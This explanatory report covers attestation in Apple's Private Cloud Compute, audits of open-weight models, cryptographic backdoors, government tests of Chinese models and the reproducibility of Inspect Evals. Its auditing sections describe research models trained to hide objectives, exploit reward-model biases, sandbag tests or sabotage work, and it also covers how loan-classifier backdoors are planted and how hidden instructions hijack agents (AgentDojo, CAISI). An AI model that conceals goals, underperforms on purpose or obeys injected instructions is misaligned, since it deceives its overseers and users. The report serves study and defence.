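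The log has to be hard to rewrite, or Apple could add a bad version for an hour and then erase the entry. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's description of it as "append-only", meaning entries can be added but not removed. Transparency logs usually achieve this with a tree of fingerprints. The operator combines the fingerprints of two entries into a fingerprint of the pair, then does the same with pairs of pairs, until a single number covers the whole log. Altering any old entry changes that number, so anyone who kept a copy of the earlier number can detect the change. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 fingerprints. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so readers need to compare the numbers they have received.

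### What researchers can inspect

Apple promised to publish the software image of every version it puts into service. ConductAtlas' *Verifiable Transparency and Public Software Inspection*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a signed inventory of the components as well. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that in October 2024 Apple also released a detailed security guide and a virtual laboratory that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac. Apple published source code for only a few components, including the one that creates and checks attestations, so researchers have to study the rest as machine code.

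That makes review slower and prevents outsiders from rebuilding the whole image from source to check whether it matches. But it avoids the problem Thompson described. If a corrupted compiler inserted a trap, the trap would be in the published image, where a researcher could in principle find it.

According to AppleInsider, Apple offers up to $1 million to anyone who can run their own code on a server with any privileges they choose. This helps with the second of the five conditions, that someone capable examines the code, since few people can analyse machine code on this scale. But the size of the reward doesn't show how many people have tried to earn it.

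Apple can change some settings while a server is running, and its guide includes an appendix on the components that use them, according to the contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas. Such settings deserve attention because a setting, not new software, stopped Grok Build's uploads. Apple's documentation lets researchers check how much these settings can alter.

Programmers with experience of such systems disagree about how useful these measures are. In the online discussion *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, one who had worked on similar technology for six years argued that reproducible builds, attestation and logs together let users audit a remote system, even after the fact. Another compared the approach to building on quicksand.

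### What users still have to trust

The weaknesses are mostly in the hardware. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early outside review of the design, approved of the way Apple's servers check software as they start. It also pointed out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". A device accepts a server because Apple has certified that the server's key belongs to a genuine Secure Enclave. If Apple certified a key that it held somewhere else, it could sign a statement naming software listed in the log while running different software. The log would not reveal this, because it would contain the fingerprint given in the false statement.

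Apple has tried to make such a deception difficult. It says that several teams inspect and photograph each server's components before sealing it, and that an outside observer monitors the process before Apple certifies the key. Requests also travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, so that an attacker who controlled one server could not easily steer a chosen person's data to it. These measures would make it hard for a few employees to cheat, but they would not stop Apple itself, which also writes the iPhone software that performs the checks.

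A government order to Apple is therefore harder to guard against than a rogue employee. Unlike an ordinary online service, Apple's design forces anyone who wants to spy on users either to publish the spying software, which researchers might notice, or to forge an attestation, which would require help from people who control the keys.

In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, a physical attack on similar protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted attestation keys. With these keys, they could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, even for AI work on Nvidia's chips. The attack shows that an attestation is reliable only if the chip that signs it is secure. It requires physical access to the server, and the researchers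 did not test it on Apple's servers.

### Siri's move to Google's model and Nvidia's chips

Apple built the first version of the system on its own chips, and the criticisms from 2024 concern that version. In June 2026 it announced a new version of its assistant, Siri. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the assistant runs a customised version of Google's Gemini model on Nvidia processors.

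Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) covers Apple's response to the worry that Google might now see users' requests. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that no Gemini software runs on the iPhone and that Siri does not use the systems on which Google runs models for its own customers. He repeated that Apple doesn't store requests and can't see them, and said that outside researchers can still verify this.

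If the published images and the log cover the new servers as they did the old ones, using Google's model doesn't by itself give Google access to anything. A model can send data only through the surrounding software, which researchers can inspect. The change of processor matters more. In 2024 the chain of trust relied entirely on hardware that Apple had designed, but now users also depend on Nvidia's chips and their connection to Apple's hardware. Federighi's assurance is a reason to expect that researchers can examine these parts, but it can't replace the results of their examination.

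### Verified software can still behave badly

| | xAI's prompt repository | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What is public | Prompt templates in plain English | Server software as machine code, with source for a few parts |
| Who can read it | Anyone | Specialists |
| What links it to the running service | xAI's word | A signed statement that the user's device checks |
| What happens if the service runs something else | Users may notice odd behaviour | The device should refuse to send data |
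| What users must trust | xAI | The chips, Apple's control of the keys, and the software on the device |

Journalists could use xAI's prompts within hours because they were easy to read, even though nothing proved that the running service used them. Apple's published software can be matched to what its service runs, but understanding it takes expert work. The two schemes also address different concerns. Apple's users want to know what happens to their data, which depends mainly on ordinary software, while people who complained about Grok wanted to know why it gave the answers it did.

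Attestation would have helped only in part. Suppose xAI had run Grok on a system like Apple's in July 2025, with the prompts and the program that assembles them included in the published image. The log would have had a dated entry for the 7 July update, and researchers could have found the old instructions in the image and checked xAI's explanation. But the system would still have accepted the update, and Grok would still have praised Hitler, because a device checks only whether the software is listed, not whether it is any good.

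The unexplained change in Grok's answers about Musk and Trump that April would have been harder to investigate. If xAI had retrained the model, the fingerprint of its weights would have changed. Outsiders would then have known that xAI had replaced the model, and when, but not what the new model had learned, because nobody can simply read that from the weights. An attestation would have shown nothing wrong when Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering, because every part of the system could have been the one xAI had published.

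## What outsiders can learn from a model's weights

People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves know which version they are using, whereas nobody outside xAI could know this about Grok. People running an open-weight model can also give it any input, record every number it computes and retrain it without asking the developer, but they can't find out what it will do by reading its weights.

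### Why nobody can read weights like source code

A reviewer of OpenClaw could find the lines of code that let someone in by username, but a language model has no such lines. The program that runs it is fairly short and mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. It turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, uses the weights to transform that list through dozens of layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next piece of text. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta used in several of the experiments below, has about 70 billion weights. None has a name or a comment beside it, because automatic training set them all through many small adjustments. A single behavior, such as flattering the user, may depend on a great many weights that also affect other behaviors.

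Researchers look at activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes two common tools for this. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model is leaning towards at that point, which may include a word it never outputs. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits activations into features, some of which match recognisable ideas. One model was trained to conceal that it knew the user was a woman. When it denied knowing this, both tools showed strong signs of "female".

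Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access, which means they can inspect the model's internals. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. Tools that analyze a model's internals require white-box access, and someone still has to interpret the hints they produce.

### A model trained to hide its aim

The best-known test of whether access to a model's weights helps is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for anything worrying, without telling them the objective or how the model had been trained.

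The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like. A reward model can have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers trained theirs in three steps:

1. They continued its training on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to one, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate.
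2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and left out the other five.
3. They trained it not to reveal its objective, even to people who tried to trick it into doing so.

The finished model also exploited the five biases it had only read about. This suggests it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams each had three days to find the model's hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model through a programming interface, and it failed. Between them, the successful teams analysed activations with sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and prompted the model in unusual ways, such as making it write the user's side of a conversation. Cywiński and colleagues explain that this can work because a model may have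 learned to keep secrets only when it speaks as the assistant.

The experiment shows that people with the weights and training data can find a hidden objective within days, without knowing what they are looking for. It is much weaker evidence that the fourth, black-box team failed because of its limited access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be that team. The teams may also have differed in skill. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result can't show how much either contributed. A developer that published only the weights would give outsiders less than those teams had.

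Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents, which can play it any number of times without remembering the answer. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined many agents' findings did so in 42%. Tools for reading activations and searching the training data were key to success, which supports the view that access helped the human teams. The success rates may be too high, however, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents.

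### Access to internals in later experiments

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on many more models, 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. The researchers used two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training against confession, which gave four versions for each behaviour. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time.

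| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a second AI setting up the conversations | 53.2% |
| Completing answers that a second AI had begun | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it in the harder groups. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

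Cywiński and colleagues found the same pattern. Reading activations helped a small AI auditor guess the secrets, but starting the model's answer with words like "My secret is" and letting it continue worked better.

Neither study gave its auditors the planted training data to search. Since Anthropic's agents relied on both activations and training data, the data may account for much of the successful human teams' advantage. Weights are still useful for the prompting methods, because anyone running the model on their own computer can write the beginning of its answer or make it speak as the user, which most chat services don't allow.

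Anyone with the weights can also train a model further. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether further training exposes models that deliberately score badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One group prepared five models, including three harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to cause false alarms. A second group had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers from the models' answers and activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than expected from tossing a coin, and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

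The second group then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. This time it classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagging model's full performance. Harmless models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. For someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, recovering its real ability matters more than deciding whether it was hiding anything. However, the test used only one team of auditors, and the researchers had built the sandbagging into the models directly.

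Auditing works better when a model doesn't conceal its behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's own auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. One researcher, helped by an automated auditor, classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur, because it lost clear evidence from individual conversations when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, so this test was easier than the others.

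All these experiments used models with behaviours that researchers had planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The experiments could overstate or understate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training leaves readable traces, which may make planted behaviours unusually easy to find. But *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that careless training can damage a model in ways that make white-box tools look less useful. The researchers took 80 published test models, each with a hidden rule for making yes-or-no decisions, and planted the same rules again using a gentler training method. The logit lens's success at revealing a model's rule tended to improve more when the gentler method restored more of the model's general abilities.

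### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testers could see the effects of the 2025 hidden objective in the model's ordinary answers, but a backdoor stays inactive until someone supplies a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice.

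In one hypothetical case, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to decide which loans to approve. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, and it could sell these approvals.

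Their first result holds for any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest company adds a check to the model. If certain small details of an input form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. As long as signatures can't be forged, nobody with only black-box access and a feasible amount of computing time can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Even someone who has seen some triggers can't use them to make new ones.

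White-box access might still expose that check, so the second result matters more for open weights. In this result, the company uses the proper training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even for someone who has the weights, the training data and those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a small network with a single hidden layer. Each proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem can't be solved in a feasible time. The problem for the first model concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the problem for the second is finding a faint pattern hidden in random data.

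The white-box proofs rule out a general guarantee that experts who inspect a model's weights will find whatever its maker has hidden. They don't cover modern language models, which are far more complicated. The theorem also does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that any released language model contains one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when an attacker plants a backdoor solely by labelling training examples as triggers or non-triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the triggers. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. But the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part, and the proof doesn't apply to attackers who tamper with the random numbers used in training or write the backdoor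 directly into the weights.

Some defences against backdoors don't depend on detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the user knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. They also suggest requiring the developer to prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. Retraining the model a little is less reliable, because they show that the signature backdoor can survive it.

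### What US testers learned from Chinese open-weight models

Most users are more likely to be harmed by weak safeguards than by a mathematically perfect backdoor, and open weights make weak safeguards easier to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese open-weight models.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528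 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Later tests found flaws that a casual user could easily miss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measured how often a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The model agreed about 26% of the time in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing it only in English would have made it look much less censored.

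In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud processors. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI's results put it about eight months behind.

| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
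|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (reasoning) | No | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 78% | 44% | 34 |

The pattern might mean that DeepSeek had trained on the public questions or very similar ones, but the difficulty of the tests could also explain it. The public tests were easier, which leaves less room for a gap, and V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on a hard security test that CAISI had built from an existing collection of challenges.

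Because the weights were open, DeepSeek could not refuse CAISI's test, see the questions or change the model partway through. Other laboratories can also run the same model to check the public part of the results. That matters because CAISI is not a neutral party. The US commerce secretary presented its first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", and nobody outside CAISI can rerun its private tests. However, CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, so it could not afterwards select only those on which the model did badly.

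Most of this work doesn't require published weights, though. Testers ran the same tests on closed models such as GPT-5. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Moonshot planned to release that model's weights by 27 July (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), so the testers apparently did not need to wait for them. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

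CAISI's published evaluations show how these models behaved in particular tests, but not what in the weights or the training caused the behaviour. Someone who wants to know why R1-0528 is so easy to hijack would learn more from its training data, which DeepSeek has not published.

### What training data adds

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the weights of its OLMo models together with the training data, the training code and copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can search the data and compare the saved copies to see when a behaviour first appeared. OLMoTrace, a tool from the same institute, finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. A match can suggest that the model copied a false statement from a particular web page, but it doesn't prove that the page caused the output.

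Researchers can also reuse the data. To see whether adding ordinary conversations would make their test models more natural, Wang and colleagues took conversations from the published data used to train OLMo 3 to follow instructions. With a model like DeepSeek's, they would have had to guess what data its developer had used.

| Question | Weights only | Weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|
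| How does the model answer a given input? | Anyone can test it | Anyone can test it |
| Had it seen the benchmark's answers? | Testers can look for indirect signs | Anyone can search the data |
| Did someone plant documents in the training data? | Testers can look for effects on behaviour | A search may find them |
| Does the stated recipe really produce these weights? | Nobody can check | Someone could repeat the training, at great expense |

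Publishing the training data could be decisive in exposing the kind of hidden objective that Anthropic's researchers planted, since anyone could find the invented documents about reward models. Somebody would still have to search the data, and OLMo's training data contain trillions of words or parts of words. AI search tools help with this, as Anthropic's agents demonstrated.

The last row of the table is the model equivalent of a reproducible build. Very few outsiders can afford to repeat the training of a large model, and small differences between processors can lead to slightly different weights even when everyone is honest. A dishonest developer could also leave documents out of the published data. Goldwasser and colleagues' second result applies even when the published data are complete, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A fully open release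 reveals much more than the weights alone, but outsiders still have to trust the people who ran the training to some extent.

Few developers release their training data. Hall and colleagues pointed out that it may contain material a developer has no right to publish. Companies also worry about copyright claims and helping competitors.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Access to a model's weights helps people misuse it as well as study it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and companies that run models as online services also filter requests and suspend abusive accounts. Someone with their own copy can train the refusals away and run the model without filters. The same freedom to retrain helped Taylor and colleagues recover abilities that the sandbagging models had concealed.

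A developer also can't take weights back once other people have copied them. The usual argument for open software, that publication leads to repairs, is weaker for model weights. A flaw in a program like OpenSSL endangers the people who run it, and they can protect themselves by installing a fix. But a model that helps with break-ins endangers third parties, and the attacker has no reason to install a safer version. Retraining can still protect a model's own users from flaws such as R1-0528's vulnerability to hijacking, if they switch to the new version.

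By December 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Moonshot can't restrict what people do with a model they have downloaded, and Kimi refused none of the hacking tasks in the UK government's tests, even though the testers had not modified it. Each successful attack cost about $42.

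Supporters of release reply that the danger should be judged against what attackers can already obtain. If a similar model is available, or if attackers can easily get around a closed model's safeguards, one more open release adds little danger. This is a good argument for releasing a model that is less capable than others already on the internet. It doesn't justify releasing the first open model to reach a new level of ability. If developers apply the argument to every release, small steps can still add up to a large increase in what anyone can do.

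Another reply is that defenders need these models too. A hospital or a small company can run an open-weight model on confidential records or private code without sending them to anyone else, and no supplier can withdraw the model later. Closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, as Madhavapeddy found before he turned to DeepSeek V4 Pro. His example supports both sides, because an attacker could have made the same switch.

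Delaying an open release would give defenders a head start like Project Glasswing's, but perhaps only a short one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models on 70 small cybersecurity tasks and found that two recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four and five months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's 2025 tests. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro also covers science, mathematics and other subjects, so it doesn't conflict with the recent four- and five-month lags.

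Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them that material much better than models with ordinary safeguards did. But a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because finding flaws in software requires much of the same knowledge as writing it.

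### The EU AI Act's exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats openness partly as a substitute for paperwork. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

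The Act waives the two documentation duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, its architecture (the design of the network) and information on how to use it. A developer outside the EU that meets these conditions also doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU. The licence must let people use, change and share the model. According to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model doesn't qualify if the developer charges for it, or if its licence allows only research or excludes companies with more than a certain number of users.

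The exemption has other limits. Open developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data because, according to the Act's preamble, releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about that data. The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also put models trained with fewer operations in this category. Developers of systemic-risk models have to provide all the documentation, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are public. A company that builds an open model into a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants, also has to meet the Act's rules for that product.

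For smaller models, the exemption spares volunteers and universities work they might not have the resources to do. But it also waives documentation of how the developer trained the model and where the data came from, and the auditing experiments give little reason to think outsiders could work this out from the weights. A public summary of the training content fills some of the gap, but it isn't detailed enough for anyone to search for a planted document. The Act doesn't require a release like OLMo's, which would allow that search.

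## Inspect Evals and the reproducibility of open evaluations

Testing a model requires an evaluation as well as access to the model's weights. When CAISI examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, it began by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores, for which it needed the benchmark. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running evaluations. Later that year, it joined Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute in launching Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that run on Inspect.

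### How an evaluation is built

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks, such as exam questions or faulty code to repair. A program gives each task to the model and collects the response. If the model acts as an agent, the program also provides tools, such as a web browser, and a sandbox for running the model's code. A scorer then marks the result. It may compare the answer with the correct one, test the repaired code, or have a second model judge the answer. A log can record the messages, tool calls and marks.

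Any of these parts can change the score. A capable model will fail a task if its tools are broken or the program stops it too early, and a badly designed scorer may reject a correct answer because of its format. Two laboratories can therefore test the same model on the same questions and get different results, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell why.

Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* explains that many organisations had been writing private versions of the same benchmarks. They duplicated work, had no outside review, and ran fewer tests than they wanted. Inspect Evals is a shared collection that lets anyone run a benchmark on any model with a single command. UK AISI now lists over 200 benchmarks in it.

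Specialist testers have moved to the toolkit too. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the company switched after a three-month trial, having already run tens of thousands of tests on its own framework. Converting its evaluations for partners who used other software had been painful. Apollo worried that switching would mean losing control over design and waiting longer for new features, but decided that Inspect's developers responded quickly enough.

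A serious evaluation also needs a lot of supporting infrastructure. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* presents a guide to the institute's own set-up, which has five layers. The first is Inspect, and the others cover containing untrusted code, recording and paying for calls to companies' models, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The guide describes every layer but links to code only where an open version exists. With it, a new group of testers doesn't have to design all this from scratch, though they still have to pay for the computers.

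### How volunteers port and check a benchmark

Many benchmarks begin as research code that accompanies a paper, and often nobody maintains that code afterwards. Porting a benchmark means rewriting it for Inspect. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how this worked in the collection's first eight months, when it grew to more than 70 evaluations. Volunteers joined five-week groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager, and each port went through several checks:

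1. The volunteer writes a plan that covers the tasks, the scoring and the way to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer review it.
2. The volunteer writes the code, and the same two people review drafts.
3. Volunteers work in pairs and run each other's ports on part of the data.
4. Someone runs a leading model and compares its score with the original result. A difference of more than 5% requires an investigation.
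5. Reviewers read the logs to confirm that a model or a person could actually complete the tasks. This exposes broken tools, and sometimes reward hacking.

The fourth check is fairly weak because running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so volunteers often use a random subset, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the data. Suppose a model's published score is 70%, and a volunteer tests a faithful port on 100 questions from a much larger set. The result will differ from 70% by more than five percentage points roughly one time in four, purely by chance. If passing means scoring within five points of the published result, a faulty port that lowers the model's true score to 65% will still pass about half the time. A check of this size will catch a scorer that rejects most correct answers, but it will miss many smaller mistakes.

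Abbas and colleagues found that differences of more than 5% were fairly common. Authors often didn't report the exact model they had used or its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Some papers left out details of the method, and some of the original code had bugs. Tests of agents have few tasks, and a model may fail all of them, so someone has to read the logs to find out whether a score of zero means that the test is hard or that it doesn't work. Volunteers also had to repeat manual tests whenever a port changed.

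Porting is a good way to find such faults because a second team rebuilding a test will notice what the original left out. But the maintainers did not count how many of the original benchmarks were faulty, so their account can't show how reliable published benchmarks are in general.

Like OpenSSL before Heartbleed, the collection was widely used but short of money. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to keep it going. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains it. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the notes to a November release, the project accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. Inspect Evals' documentation describes AI agents that help maintainers read logs and review evaluations.

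### Comparing two models on the same questions

People mostly use benchmarks to decide which of two models is better, but a difference in scores may be due to chance. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the testers had drawn different questions. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* asks contributors to report the standard error with every average.

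If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise than comparing the two averages. The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and takes the mean of these differences. The standard error of that mean is

SE = SD / √N

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

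Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. Both are right on 56, both are wrong on 26, only A is right on 14, and only B is right on 4, so A scores 70% and B scores 60%. Subtracting B's score from A's on each question gives +1 on 14 questions, −1 on 4 and 0 on the other 82. These differences have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.414. Dividing the standard deviation by √100 gives a standard error of about 0.041, so A leads by 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 18.

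If the tester ignores the pairing and combines the two models' separate standard errors of 4.6 and 4.9 points, the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.9²), or about 6.7 points. The interval then runs from −3 to 23 points, so the tester can no longer conclude from the same data that A is better. Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes that shared difficulty.

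Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Abbas and colleagues test 100 random questions ten times each, then choose a number of repeats, K, large enough that the average variance within a question, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance between questions. Further repeats then add little, and narrowing the interval requires more questions.

An outsider needs both models' results on every question to calculate a paired comparison, but a typical announcement gives only the two averages.

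### A census of claims that nobody can replay

In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tested how much of this detail survives. Using a fixed copy of Inspect Evals, they tried to reconstruct a past claim for each evaluation, such as which of several models had done best. They excluded four of the copy's 129 candidates because these relied on outside files that could change, and a fifth, AgentDojo, because an earlier audit had covered it.

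Qin and Tong could analyse only 14 of the remaining 124 evaluations, because the other 110 lacked evidence that the reconstruction required. Seven of the 110 belonged to a random sample of ten that they studied separately. For the other 103, they recorded the first missing piece of evidence.

| First missing item | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Files that could be matched to a particular model, test version and run | 47 |
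| Several models' answers to the same tasks | 35 |
| The decisions of the model that acted as judge | 9 |
| One clearly defined quantity to compare | 8 |
| A rule for unfinished tasks | 2 |
| Other | 2 |

The missing material was sometimes small. MMIU, a test of how well models understand sets of images, has 11,698 questions and 25.5 gigabytes of public data. A list of the answer letters each model chose would have been enough to recalculate the scores, but none was public. In a hacking test with 78 tasks, a run of Google's Gemini had stopped after 42. Counting the other 36 as failures would have invented results, and leaving them out would have compared Gemini with its rivals on different tasks.

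The census measures whether outsiders can replay old claims, so the 110 claims that could not be replayed could all be correct. Qin and Tong state that the 110 stops are "not evidence that the benchmarks are defective". They searched only the collection and the papers, data and documentation it links to, so some developers may have the missing logs on their own machines. They also studied only one version of one collection, so the 89% failure rate may not hold for other benchmarks.

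Running a benchmark again can show how a model performs today, but it can't recover what happened in the run behind a published claim. The company may have changed or withdrawn the model, and even the same model produces new answers in a new run. Inspect can record nearly everything needed to replay the original run, but someone has to keep the logs and publish them.

This is another form of the fifth condition, that the published version is the one that runs. People can read a benchmark's code without knowing whether it produced the score that is quoted, just as readers of xAI's repository could study a prompt without knowing whether Grok was using it.

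### One set of attacks, two rankings

AgentDojo shows why outsiders might want the original results. It tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Its creators published the outcome of each run, so Qin and Tong could apply several scoring rules to the same attacks on three models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

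| Scoring rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published rule | 1.113 | 20.827 | 27.186 |
| Every available run | 1.113 | 14.120 | 27.186 |
| Average across groups of tasks | 1.473 | 26.731 | 30.665 |
| Only runs in which the agent completed the user's task | 1.316 | 32.000 | 19.745 |
| Worst group of tasks | 3.810 | 66.667 | 57.143 |

The first row corresponds to 7, 131 and 171 successful attacks in 629 runs, which puts Gemini ahead of GPT-4o-mini. The fourth rule drops every run in which the agent failed to do what its user asked. In the remaining runs, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-4o-mini and more often against Gemini, so the two models change places. Claude comes first under all five rules.

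Both orders are defensible. Someone who fears any successful attack would count them all. Someone more worried about attacks that go unnoticed might prefer the fourth rule, because users have little reason to check what else an agent did if it finished its job. Qin and Tong accepted the first two rules as reasonable readings of the original claim, and both rules give the same full order. They classed the other three as disputed. The published ranking therefore holds under the rules they accepted, but whether Gemini or GPT-4o-mini ranks higher depends on the rule.

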